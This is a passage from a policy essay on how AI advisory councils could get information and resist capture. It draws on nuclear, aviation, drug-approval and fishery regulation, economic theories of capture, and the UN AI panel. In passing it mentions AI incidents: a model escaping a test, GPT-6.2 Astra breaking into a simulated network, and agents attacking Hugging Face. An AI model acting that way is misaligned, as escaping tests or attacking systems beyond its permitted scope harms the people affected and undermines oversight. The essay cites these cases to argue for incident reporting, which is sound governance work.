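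The experts may also struggle to find grounds for one. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on their behalf, but they have to justify the request, and the evidence they need may be inside the company. An expert can test a public chatbot herself, but she may not know about a model that a company uses only in its laboratory in California, and the Act probably doesn't cover that model anyway.

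### The reactor safeguards committee

American nuclear regulation gives independent experts much earlier access. In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside scientists and engineers, reviewed plans for an experimental reactor near Detroit and said there was too little information to be sure it would be safe there. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept the report private and approved construction that August.

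Members of Congress were angry when they found out. In 1957 they wrote the committee into law, required it to review applications to build and run power reactors, and made its reports public except for classified material. The reactor near Detroit was still built, and part of its fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was injured.

The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. The members read the company's application and the safety review by the commission's staff, then question the people who wrote both. They can close a session to discuss trade secrets or security, but their conclusions go into a public letter. The commission can reject the advice, but the reactor's opponents will already have read it.

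This works because a company can't run a power reactor without a licence, so it has to hand over its files. No frontier developer needs a licence to train a model. The nearest opportunity for review might be a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A review committee could use that time to read the test results and question the engineers. But if the law only imposed a delay, the company could wait without disclosing anything.

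The reactor committee has a basis in law, so President Trump couldn't abolish it by himself. But in May 2025 he ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and have it concentrate on new or unusual issues.

### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator working inside a company could learn about an unreleased model before any licence application or safety report exists. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would too.

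There is little public evidence that either company has carried this out. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Eleven weeks after his first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei argued that only a legal requirement would make every company comply. He has a point, since a company that lets evaluators in may have to delay a product while a rival that keeps them out releases its own.

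David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science council, objects that rules like Amodei's would create fixed costs that large companies can absorb but start-ups can't. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by applying such rules only to the few companies that train the most capable models. They would then need another way to monitor smaller models, which people can sometimes download and strip of their safeguards.

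Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss important information. In 2012 the main US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase, yet the bank lost around $6 billion on complex bets by traders in London. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left figures about those trades out of its regular reports to the regulator, and that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs. Similarly, an AI evaluator based at a company could spend months studying a chatbot without learning about an experimental model in the same building.

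An evaluator needs a list of every model the company is training or using, and should be able to search its incident records without asking first. She also needs to be able to warn a government testing body without the company's permission. The White House Accord, a one-page pledge, lets companies hire their own auditors and does not set out these rights. The bill described by Transformer would have the largest developers hire an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that had missed obvious dangers, but each developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

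### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach to the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

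Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency that can't punish them. Experienced analysts read the reports and sometimes phone the writer for details. They remove anything that could identify the writer before adding reports to a public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others who can fix it.

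The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an accidental violation if she reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The reporting system receives about 100,000 reports a year. These can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

A second body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, turns safety data into decisions. Government and industry set it up in the late 1990s, and its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and federal agencies. They studied past crashes, chose the most promising fixes and agreed who would make them. They aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent within ten years, and by 2007 the team reported a fall of 83 percent. The team was not responsible for the whole fall, because airlines were also buying safer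 aircraft and better warning equipment.

Good data doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 cases, recorded over about three years before the crash, in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come too close near the airport.

A similar system for AI could have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for weeks before the company told the Australian government. An engineer with a safe, confidential reporting channel could have reported it immediately.

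But confidentiality is harder to provide in AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. If an AI model escapes from a test at one of a few frontier developers, perhaps ten people know about it, and their manager could guess who reported it. The FAA can reward pilots for reporting by waiving penalties for breaking its rules. Few rules apply to AI developers, so protection from being sacked or sued by an employer would matter more to an AI engineer than a waiver.

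Aviation also has compulsory reporting and official investigations for serious accidents, so it doesn't rely on confidential reports alone. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, British MPs wrote to ministers to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, according to UK Parliament. An AI council would probably need both a legal duty on companies to report serious incidents and a confidential system for employees who think their company has missed or hidden one.

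### Would private bodies know more?

Some supporters of private oversight expect private inspectors to know more about AI than a government regulator could. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme in which developers could choose to let private bodies check their safety practices. Government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which could compete with different standards and methods. Participating developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

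Private bodies would have some advantages. They could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. A company might also show more to an inspector whose approval protects it in court. Ball adds that a third party could help developers share safety information that competition law makes it hard for them to share directly.

AISI's record weakens the claim, because AISI has built a strong technical team inside government and tested major models before release. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and hostile hackers that a private inspector might never see. And since Ball's scheme is voluntary, a developer that fears what an inspector would find can stay out.

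Inspectors may not pass on what they learn. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the FAA relied partly on Boeing employees it had authorised to check the company's work. A congressional investigation later found that some of them knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the aircraft's new flight control software. They did not tell the FAA. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Independent bodies of the kind Ball proposes would be further from the company than Boeing's own staff were, but they might still not share what they know with a regulator or a national council.

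Private inspectors may well learn more than a regulator about one company's systems. But a council overseeing a national strategy also needs to compare companies, so it would benefit only if the law required inspectors to give it their test results and incident records.

### Secrecy creates two classes of member

Some of this information has to stay secret. A full account of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network could help criminals, and a company's training methods may be worth billions of dollars to its rivals. But if only some council members can read the evidence, the others have to vote without the information they need to decide well.

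The United States already has this problem with its rules for reviewing frontier models. In September 2026 the rules were secret, and the only companies that had read them were large ones, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and change, had mostly been left out. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the rules. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them, and the government released 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). If a council discussed whether the reviews were strict enough, a member from a consumer group would have to guess at rules that a member from a large developer had read.

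Security clearance can divide members in the same way. A clearance lets someone see classified information after a background check, which can take months. The government decides who passes and can usually withdraw the clearance later. A minister who has to accept an unwelcome member may therefore still be able to keep that member from seeing the most important papers.

Councils have three common ways of handling secret material.

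| Method | Who sees the full evidence | What other members get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared subgroup | A few members | The subgroup's conclusions | Others have to trust the subgroup |
| Written summary | Whoever writes it | The same few pages for everyone | The writer chooses what to leave out |
| Confidentiality agreement | Every member who signs | Nothing, if they refuse to sign | Members can't consult the groups they represent |

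A subgroup with security clearances can tell the public a lot about classified work. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members had clearances, reported on a programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three members wanted to end the programme, and the report explained why the other two disagreed. Readers could follow the argument without seeing the classified files, though it helped that a leak had already made the programme public.

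A council could copy this model for the most dangerous AI evidence, such as results on biological weapons. The whole council should choose the subgroup and include at least one member who doesn't work for government or a developer. The subgroup could then publish its conclusion, how many members supported it, and any dissent.

Most trade secrets need only limited protection. A confidentiality agreement could let every member read a developer's test results but disclose them only to warn a regulator about a serious danger. The agreement could expire when the model goes on sale. To keep a particular page confidential after that, the developer would have to show an independent tester that it would still help a competitor or a criminal. If the agreement had no end date, a union representative who learned in March that a hiring program was unreliable might still be unable to warn her members in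 December, after employers had started using it.

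## Conflicts of interest and capture

A member of an AI council has a conflict of interest if she could gain or lose personally from its advice, for example because she owns shares in a developer. This is a fact about her circumstances, and she may still give excellent advice. Capture is about a body's decisions, so nobody can prove it just by counting the members who own shares.

### Why companies try harder than the public

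Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each a year and would be worth $4 a year to each of 50 million people. The benefits are twice the costs, so a government should adopt the rule. But each company would be willing to spend up to $20 million a year to stop it, while a citizen's $4 benefit is probably worth less to her than the hour it would take to write to her representative. She would also get the $4 if only other people wrote. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

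On a council that advises on general AI strategy, this imbalance tends to favour adoption over safety. A grant for AI adoption goes to particular companies, which know they want it, whereas a lower risk of an AI-assisted epidemic benefits everyone, but hardly anyone would notice it.

Olson's argument suggests that companies will be heard, though they won't always agree with one another. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political network with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

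The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. He gave the example of American states in the early 1930s, which tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways. This protected the railways. Capture can therefore produce strict rules as well as weak ones. A large AI developer might welcome a licence that costs $10 million if its smaller rivals couldn't afford one.

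Pressure can also come from outside the AI industry. Ball, who favours private inspectors, points out that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, all of whom could try to use a central regulator to protect themselves. He adds that capture can happen without corruption.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, an information advantage over regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AI has all three. But people accuse regulators of capture much more often than they prove it. In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a Tobin Project book, the editors complained that researchers had neither demonstrated nor disproved many of these claims.

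### The price of silence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) how a company can benefit from capture without changing any rules. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency for information about a company. The agency can hide what it finds but can't invent evidence. If the company profits from the legislature's ignorance, it can give the agency some of that profit in return for silence.

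Suppose a government tester finds a dangerous flaw in a new AI model, and reporting it would cost the developer $50 million in delayed sales. The developer probably won't offer her cash, which would be a crime, but it might hint at a well-paid job. Favours like this are an inefficient way to pay someone, so suppose each dollar the developer spends is worth only 20 cents to her. To be sure of her report, the government would have to make honesty worth at least:

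k × G = 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

Here G is what the developer gains from the tester's silence, and k is the value to her of each dollar it spends. A sense of duty counts towards the $10 million, and many testers would report the flaw out of duty alone. But if a government can't rely on duty, it can't afford to pay bonuses of that size instead.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that the best response is to reduce what interest groups have at stake. If the developer could keep selling an older model while it fixed the flaw, the delay might cost it only $5 million, and the price of silence would fall to $1 million. A two-year ban on the tester working for the developer might also cut k to 0.05 and the price to $250,000.

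"The Politics of Government Decision-Making: A Theory of Regulatory Capture" (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) also finds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. In AI testing, a developer that wants to hide a bad result only needs the tester to stay silent, while a safety group can't get the tester to report a flaw that doesn't exist.

### A public-interest group as a second watchdog

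In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal role in regulation. They thought that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by fighting them in court, but that close cooperation makes officials easier to capture. The group would be able to see all the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with companies, and bring a case itself if the regulator refused to. A company would then gain much less from capturing the regulator alone.

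Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator stays quiet about a danger and a 40 percent chance that the group does. If they act independently, both stay quiet only 12 percent of the time. But if the group depends on the same company that offers jobs to the regulator's staff, it may stay quiet whenever the regulator does. Both would then stay quiet 30 percent of the time, the same as if there were no group.

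American drug regulation shows how conflicts of interest can arise on advisory bodies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists for advice on new drugs. By law each committee includes a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At about 11 percent, the organisation had received money that year from the maker of the drug under review.

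These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors if they couldn't identify any. They did not test whether the ties affected votes. Representatives often failed to mention these ties at meetings, and only about 2 percent of the FDA's disclosure form covers them.

Companies can also pay for support from the audience. In 2015 an FDA advisory committee considered flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, many of the speakers who called for its approval at the public hearing had received money from its maker, such as travel funding, or came from groups in a campaign coalition. The committee backed the drug 18 to 6.

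Ayres and Braithwaite expected some groups to be captured. They proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a charity that went soft on companies could lose its place to a tougher one. However, competition could lead a group to reject a sensible compromise in order to look tough. It also requires more than one capable group, and few charities can assess a frontier developer's safety tests.

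### Do financial ties change votes?

The FDA's drug committees provide some of the best evidence on conflicts of interest, because the public can see members' votes and many of their financial ties. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers that appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, while the other members cast 56 percent of theirs for them. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

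*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes that case and examines how typical it was, using 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, yet members withdrew in only about 1 percent of cases. The paper also analyses votes on specific drugs at 76 meetings. Excluding everyone with a conflict usually made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it never changed the outcome.

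At meetings where members disagreed, those with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than those without one. The result was strongest for members with ties to the maker's competitors, who might have been expected to oppose the drug. This may be because people who work for drug companies tend to think well of drugs in general. The study had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the maker itself, too few to show much. It came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned for fuller disclosure, but that interest makes the finding that no outcome changed more believable.

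In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties.

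An odds ratio can make a difference in votes seem larger than it is. If 60 percent of members without ties vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 69 percent of members tied only to its maker do so. Among the maker's own advisers, the share would be about 88 percent.

None of this proves that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that members who received speaking or similar fees from both the maker and its competitors were less likely to vote for the maker than members with no ties. Experts whom several companies hire may be the most respected ones, who can risk disappointing any single client.

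These findings might suggest that an AI council comparing two companies' models should prefer a consultant who works for five developers to one who works for a single developer. That preference may not help when the council considers rules for the whole industry. A drug company often gains when the FDA rejects a competitor's product, but AI developers can all lose from the same rule, such as a law on outside tests. The President's science council has this problem in its study of AI risk.

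Excluding people with conflicts has drawbacks too. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that conflicts were only weakly associated with votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. The paper also found that after Congress tightened the rules, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval increased. Less expert members may find it harder to spot flaws in a company's evidence.

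Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a committee without the expertise it needs. In September 2005, a committee met to consider the diabetes drug muraglitazar. The drug's effect on the heart was a central question, but no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee recommended approval. The next month, independent researchers published an analysis that linked the drug to more deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and the drug's makers later abandoned it.

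### When fishers vote on fishing

Eight regional councils manage fishing in American federal waters, and many of their members fish for a living. Congress created them in 1976 so that people who knew the industry could help run it. They have considerable authority in practice. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal campaign group that wants to curb the councils' power, says in *Fishery management councils are unaccountable and must be fixed by Congress* that they have passed more than 5,000 rules, and that records requests turned up only six that the commerce secretary had rejected in whole or in part.

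Commercial fishing interests held 49 percent of the appointed voting seats on the eight US Regional Fishery Management Councils between 1990 and 2001, recreational fishing interests held 33 percent, and everyone else held 17 percent (Okey, 2003, *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*). In 2002 the federal fisheries agency classed 93 of 304 fish populations as overfished or exploited at unsustainable levels. A Stanford University study attributed the continuing decline in fish populations to the councils' conflicts of interest, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Conflicts of interest mar U.S. fishing councils*. *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2003), a summary of the study, also cites a lack of diverse views and an emphasis on short-term gain.

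It is harder to show that fishers' seats caused the overfishing. In *Investigating interest group representation on the Pacific Fisheries Management Council*, Holahan (2012) reasoned that commercial members would vote as a bloc if they had captured the council. He mapped votes from 2006 to 2009 and found that where members came from explained their votes better than which industry they represented.

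Other evidence suggests that capture can work through government members. In a 2010 study of the US regional fishery management councils, Thomas and colleagues found that state and federal officials tended to vote with the fishing interests of their state. Dovell summarises this work in an undergraduate thesis, *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2018), but objects that only four of the eight councils recorded individual votes and that officials hold few of the seats. Dovell instead tested whether fishing interests influenced catch limits, and found no significant influence before 2010.

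The councils' recusal rules leave a lot of room for self-interest. A member can't vote on a decision that would disproportionately benefit her own business, but she can join the discussion, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Financial Disclosure Statements*. The voting ban applies only if her interest is significant, which means more than 10 percent of the catch, of its processing or marketing, or of the boats using the same gear (Federal Register, 2020). A member whose company takes 9 percent of the catch can therefore vote on next year's catch limit.

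The rules can also produce odd results. If a company takes 18 percent of the catch, someone who owns half the company counts as having 9 percent and can vote, but a salaried employee counts as having the full 18 percent and can't. A trade association's representative can usually vote even when a decision greatly affects its members, because the rules treat the association's finances as separate from theirs. Two of the councils questioned this treatment. The agency replied that Congress wanted such people to keep serving as long as they disclosed their interests.

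An AI council that copied these rules could bar an OpenAI executive from voting on a testing law but let a lobbyist for an association of AI developers vote on it. The council would do better to ask who pays a member and whether the payer would gain from the decision, whatever the member's job title.

In 2006, Congress limited conflicts of interest in another way. Each fishery council has a committee of scientists that recommends how much of a species people can safely catch. Councils could once ignore this advice, but now they can't set a limit above the scientists' figure, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*. They can still set a lower one. The requirement to have catch limits and end overfishing applied to all federal fisheries by the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*.

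By 2023 the fisheries agency said that 94 percent of stocks with a known status were not subject to overfishing. The reform probably helped, though earlier laws had already required councils to rebuild depleted stocks. But the reform didn't remove outside influence completely. Dovell found that recreational fishing interests had a meaningful effect on limits after 2010, the opposite of what she had expected.

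A national AI strategy could use a similar ceiling. Government testers could set the highest level of danger at which a company may release a model, and the council could lower that limit but not raise it. Company members could then argue about costs without being able to overrule a scientific finding. Fishery scientists have decades of catch records and generally agree on what overfishing means, but AI testers don't yet have an accepted measure of danger. Their ceiling would therefore depend much more on judgement, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby the people who set it.

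### Company influence on AI policy

Capture in AI policy has been studied much less than capture in drug or fisheries policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too much over others.

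The interviews record what informed people thought in the early years of AI policy. They don't measure how often companies succeeded, because the researchers asked for opinions and did not compare policies before and after lobbying. Since then, some company leaders have started publicly asking for regulation, which may reflect sincere concern, an attempt to shape the rules, or both.

Later work examines particular routes of influence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use their own safety techniques and evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how public comments introduce evidence to regulators. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the 143 members of the committee drafting technical standards for the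 EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. This is evidence of access, but showing capture would require comparing the companies' proposals with the standards the committee adopts and with what independent engineers would have chosen.

### The dispute over Europe's expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up in June 2018, had 52 members. Nearly half came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained that only four members were ethicists. His draft "red lines", which disappeared from the group's ethics guidelines, had included autonomous weapons and AI systems that people could no longer understand or control, so the dispute concerned safety as well as civil rights. He called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies used a debate about ethics to delay binding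 law.

The group's supporters can point out that it also included consumer organisations, the digital rights group Access Now and Europe's main trade union confederation. The Commission also published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, wrote in *Establishing the Rules for Building Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the guidelines set a clear benchmark for judging how responsibly people develop AI. Even Metzinger called them the best in the world on the subject, although he was not proud of the compromise.

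Later events partly support both sides. In June 2019, two months after publishing the guidelines, the same group recommended banning AI systems that score individuals on a mass scale. The AI Act of 2024 bans some social scoring and mentions the group's principles in its preamble. Industry members seem to have weakened the wording of one document without controlling the policy that followed. But the guidelines were voluntary and the Act took five more years, which benefited companies that wanted to avoid binding rules. It is uncertain whether the Commission would have acted faster without the group.

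### Conflicts outside industry

Academics may depend on companies too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that, in computer science departments at four leading North American universities, more than half of the academics whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute on AI ethics. A professor with no company funding may still need access to a developer's models for research, and a disclosure form that covers only money will not reveal this.

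Much of civil society relies on a few donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists in congressional offices through another organisation. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he later moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. His money has paid for research that few others would support, including work critical of AI companies. But if five safety charities on a council share one main donor, a minister shouldn't count their agreement as five independent opinions.

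A member can also be biased without receiving anything. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", where a member already holds a firm view on a question. A researcher who has warned of AI disasters for ten years may find it embarrassing to admit that a model is safe, and one who has dismissed such warnings has the opposite problem. Excluding everyone with a firm opinion would remove most of the experts, so a council does better to include people who disagree with each other.

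Governments also have conflicts of interest when they promote the industry they oversee. Canada promised the AI company Cohere up to $240 million in 2024, and the next year appointed Cohere's chief AI officer to the safety group of the national task force. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI testing centre in 2025, it also told the centre to help protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. That could make it awkward for the centre to give a foreign government good reasons to restrict an American model.

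### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power from 1954. By the early 1970s, critics had learned that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident. Long public hearings on those systems in 1972 and 1973 damaged the commission's reputation. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Another agency took over research and development.

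The split gave the regulator a clearer job but did not immediately change its habits. Most of the safety staff came from the old commission. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. Some people now complain instead that the regulator has become too cautious because it has no duty to promote nuclear power and gets blamed for accidents but receives no credit for clean electricity. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology.

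A government could make a similar split in AI by moving its testers out of any department with growth or adoption targets. The testing body could have its own budget and a fixed-term director. Britain's AI Security Institute would then no longer share a chain of command with the Taskforce that promotes adoption. Nuclear regulators kept their licensing powers when they left the promotional agency, but an AI institute without legal powers depends partly on its closeness to the prime minister, so independence could make it easy to ignore. A government that separates its testers should at the same time give them a legal right to see models.

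### Comparing the remedies

The common remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What other people know about a member's ties | Ties that the form doesn't ask about |
| Recusal | Who votes on a particular decision | What the member says before the vote |
| Cooling-off period | How soon an official can take an industry job | Jobs that start after the period ends |
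| Cap on industry seats | How many votes companies have | Allies who hold other kinds of seat |
| Public funding | Whom academics and charities depend on | Their new dependence on the government |

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was too high suggested about $20 if they kept this secret and $24 if they disclosed it. Disclosure seemed to make them feel freer to exaggerate, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A council should publish its members' ties but not assume that this solves the problem.

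Recusal works best when only a few members have a conflict. If the council is choosing a company to build a public data centre, the bidders' employees can leave the room while the others decide. If it is considering a testing law that affects every developer, recusal would remove everyone who has seen a developer's private results. The council could instead question those members in public, then finish its discussion and vote without them. Unlike the fishery rules, this would keep them from arguing their case right up to the vote.

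A cooling-off period makes a future job less valuable as a reward for silence. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded Britain's AI safety institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The official watchdog on such jobs told him not to lobby the government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. He said he would give the pay to a charity he had founded. Stricter bans would make it harder to recruit people who understand advanced AI, such as Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, who worked at OpenAI before she joined the government. A council could reasonably set a one-year limit for most members and a longer one for those who had seen a company's confidential test results.

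Caps on industry seats are harder to enforce than to announce. Okey suggested that Congress fix the shares of seats on the fishery councils by law, as an experiment to test whether having more members from the general public would improve fishery management. An AI council could try the same thing, but it would need a rule for professors who own start-ups. On a 13-member council, cutting the companies from six seats to four would raise the number of allies they need to win a vote from one to three. But if three of the professors depend on company grants, the cap may change very little.

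Public funding addresses that dependence. Since the 1980s, California's utility regulator has paid consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, at utility customers' expense. The groups have to do the work before they know whether they will be paid, which is hard for a small charity. A government could instead put a levy of 0.1 percent on the revenue of the largest AI developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $50 million a year. An independent board could award the money as five-year grants, so that neither a minister nor a developer could cut off a group's funding for publishing an unwelcome report.

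## Bodies that serve several countries

Unlike a national AI council, which advises a government that can pass laws, a body made up of states has no government above it to act on its advice. Its members also have their own companies and secrets to protect.

In November 2023, for example, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's planned AI Act and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral, a new company hoping to catch up with OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The Act still included binding rules, partly because the European Parliament insisted on them, but most international bodies have no parliament that could do this.

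Britain and the United States are close allies and belong to the same network of AI testing institutes, yet the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.

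More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, the Philippine news site Inquirer reported. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine, which abstained, objected to a Russian member because he is a manager at a state-owned bank.

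The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and the rest have one. China and the United States together hold a tenth of the seats, but they have 90 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. That figure is from the panel's first report, as cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Counting members by nationality slightly understates the American presence, because at least five members from other countries also hold posts in the United States.

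Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel's own list, *Panel Members*, includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UN's AI panel sets no rules and enforces no standards, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. It publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. The resolution excludes military AI and gives the panel no power to demand information from companies.

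It also says very little about how the panel should reach its conclusions. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They settled on a vague text, so the panel has had to write its own procedures, according to Oweke, who used to represent the developing countries in UN talks on AI. Britain asked the members to publish the procedures they agreed on.

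The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. A disclaimer in the report describes the content as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that presenting a consensus hides disagreements the panel should have shown. They also note that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates and members to disclose their conflicts of interest but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

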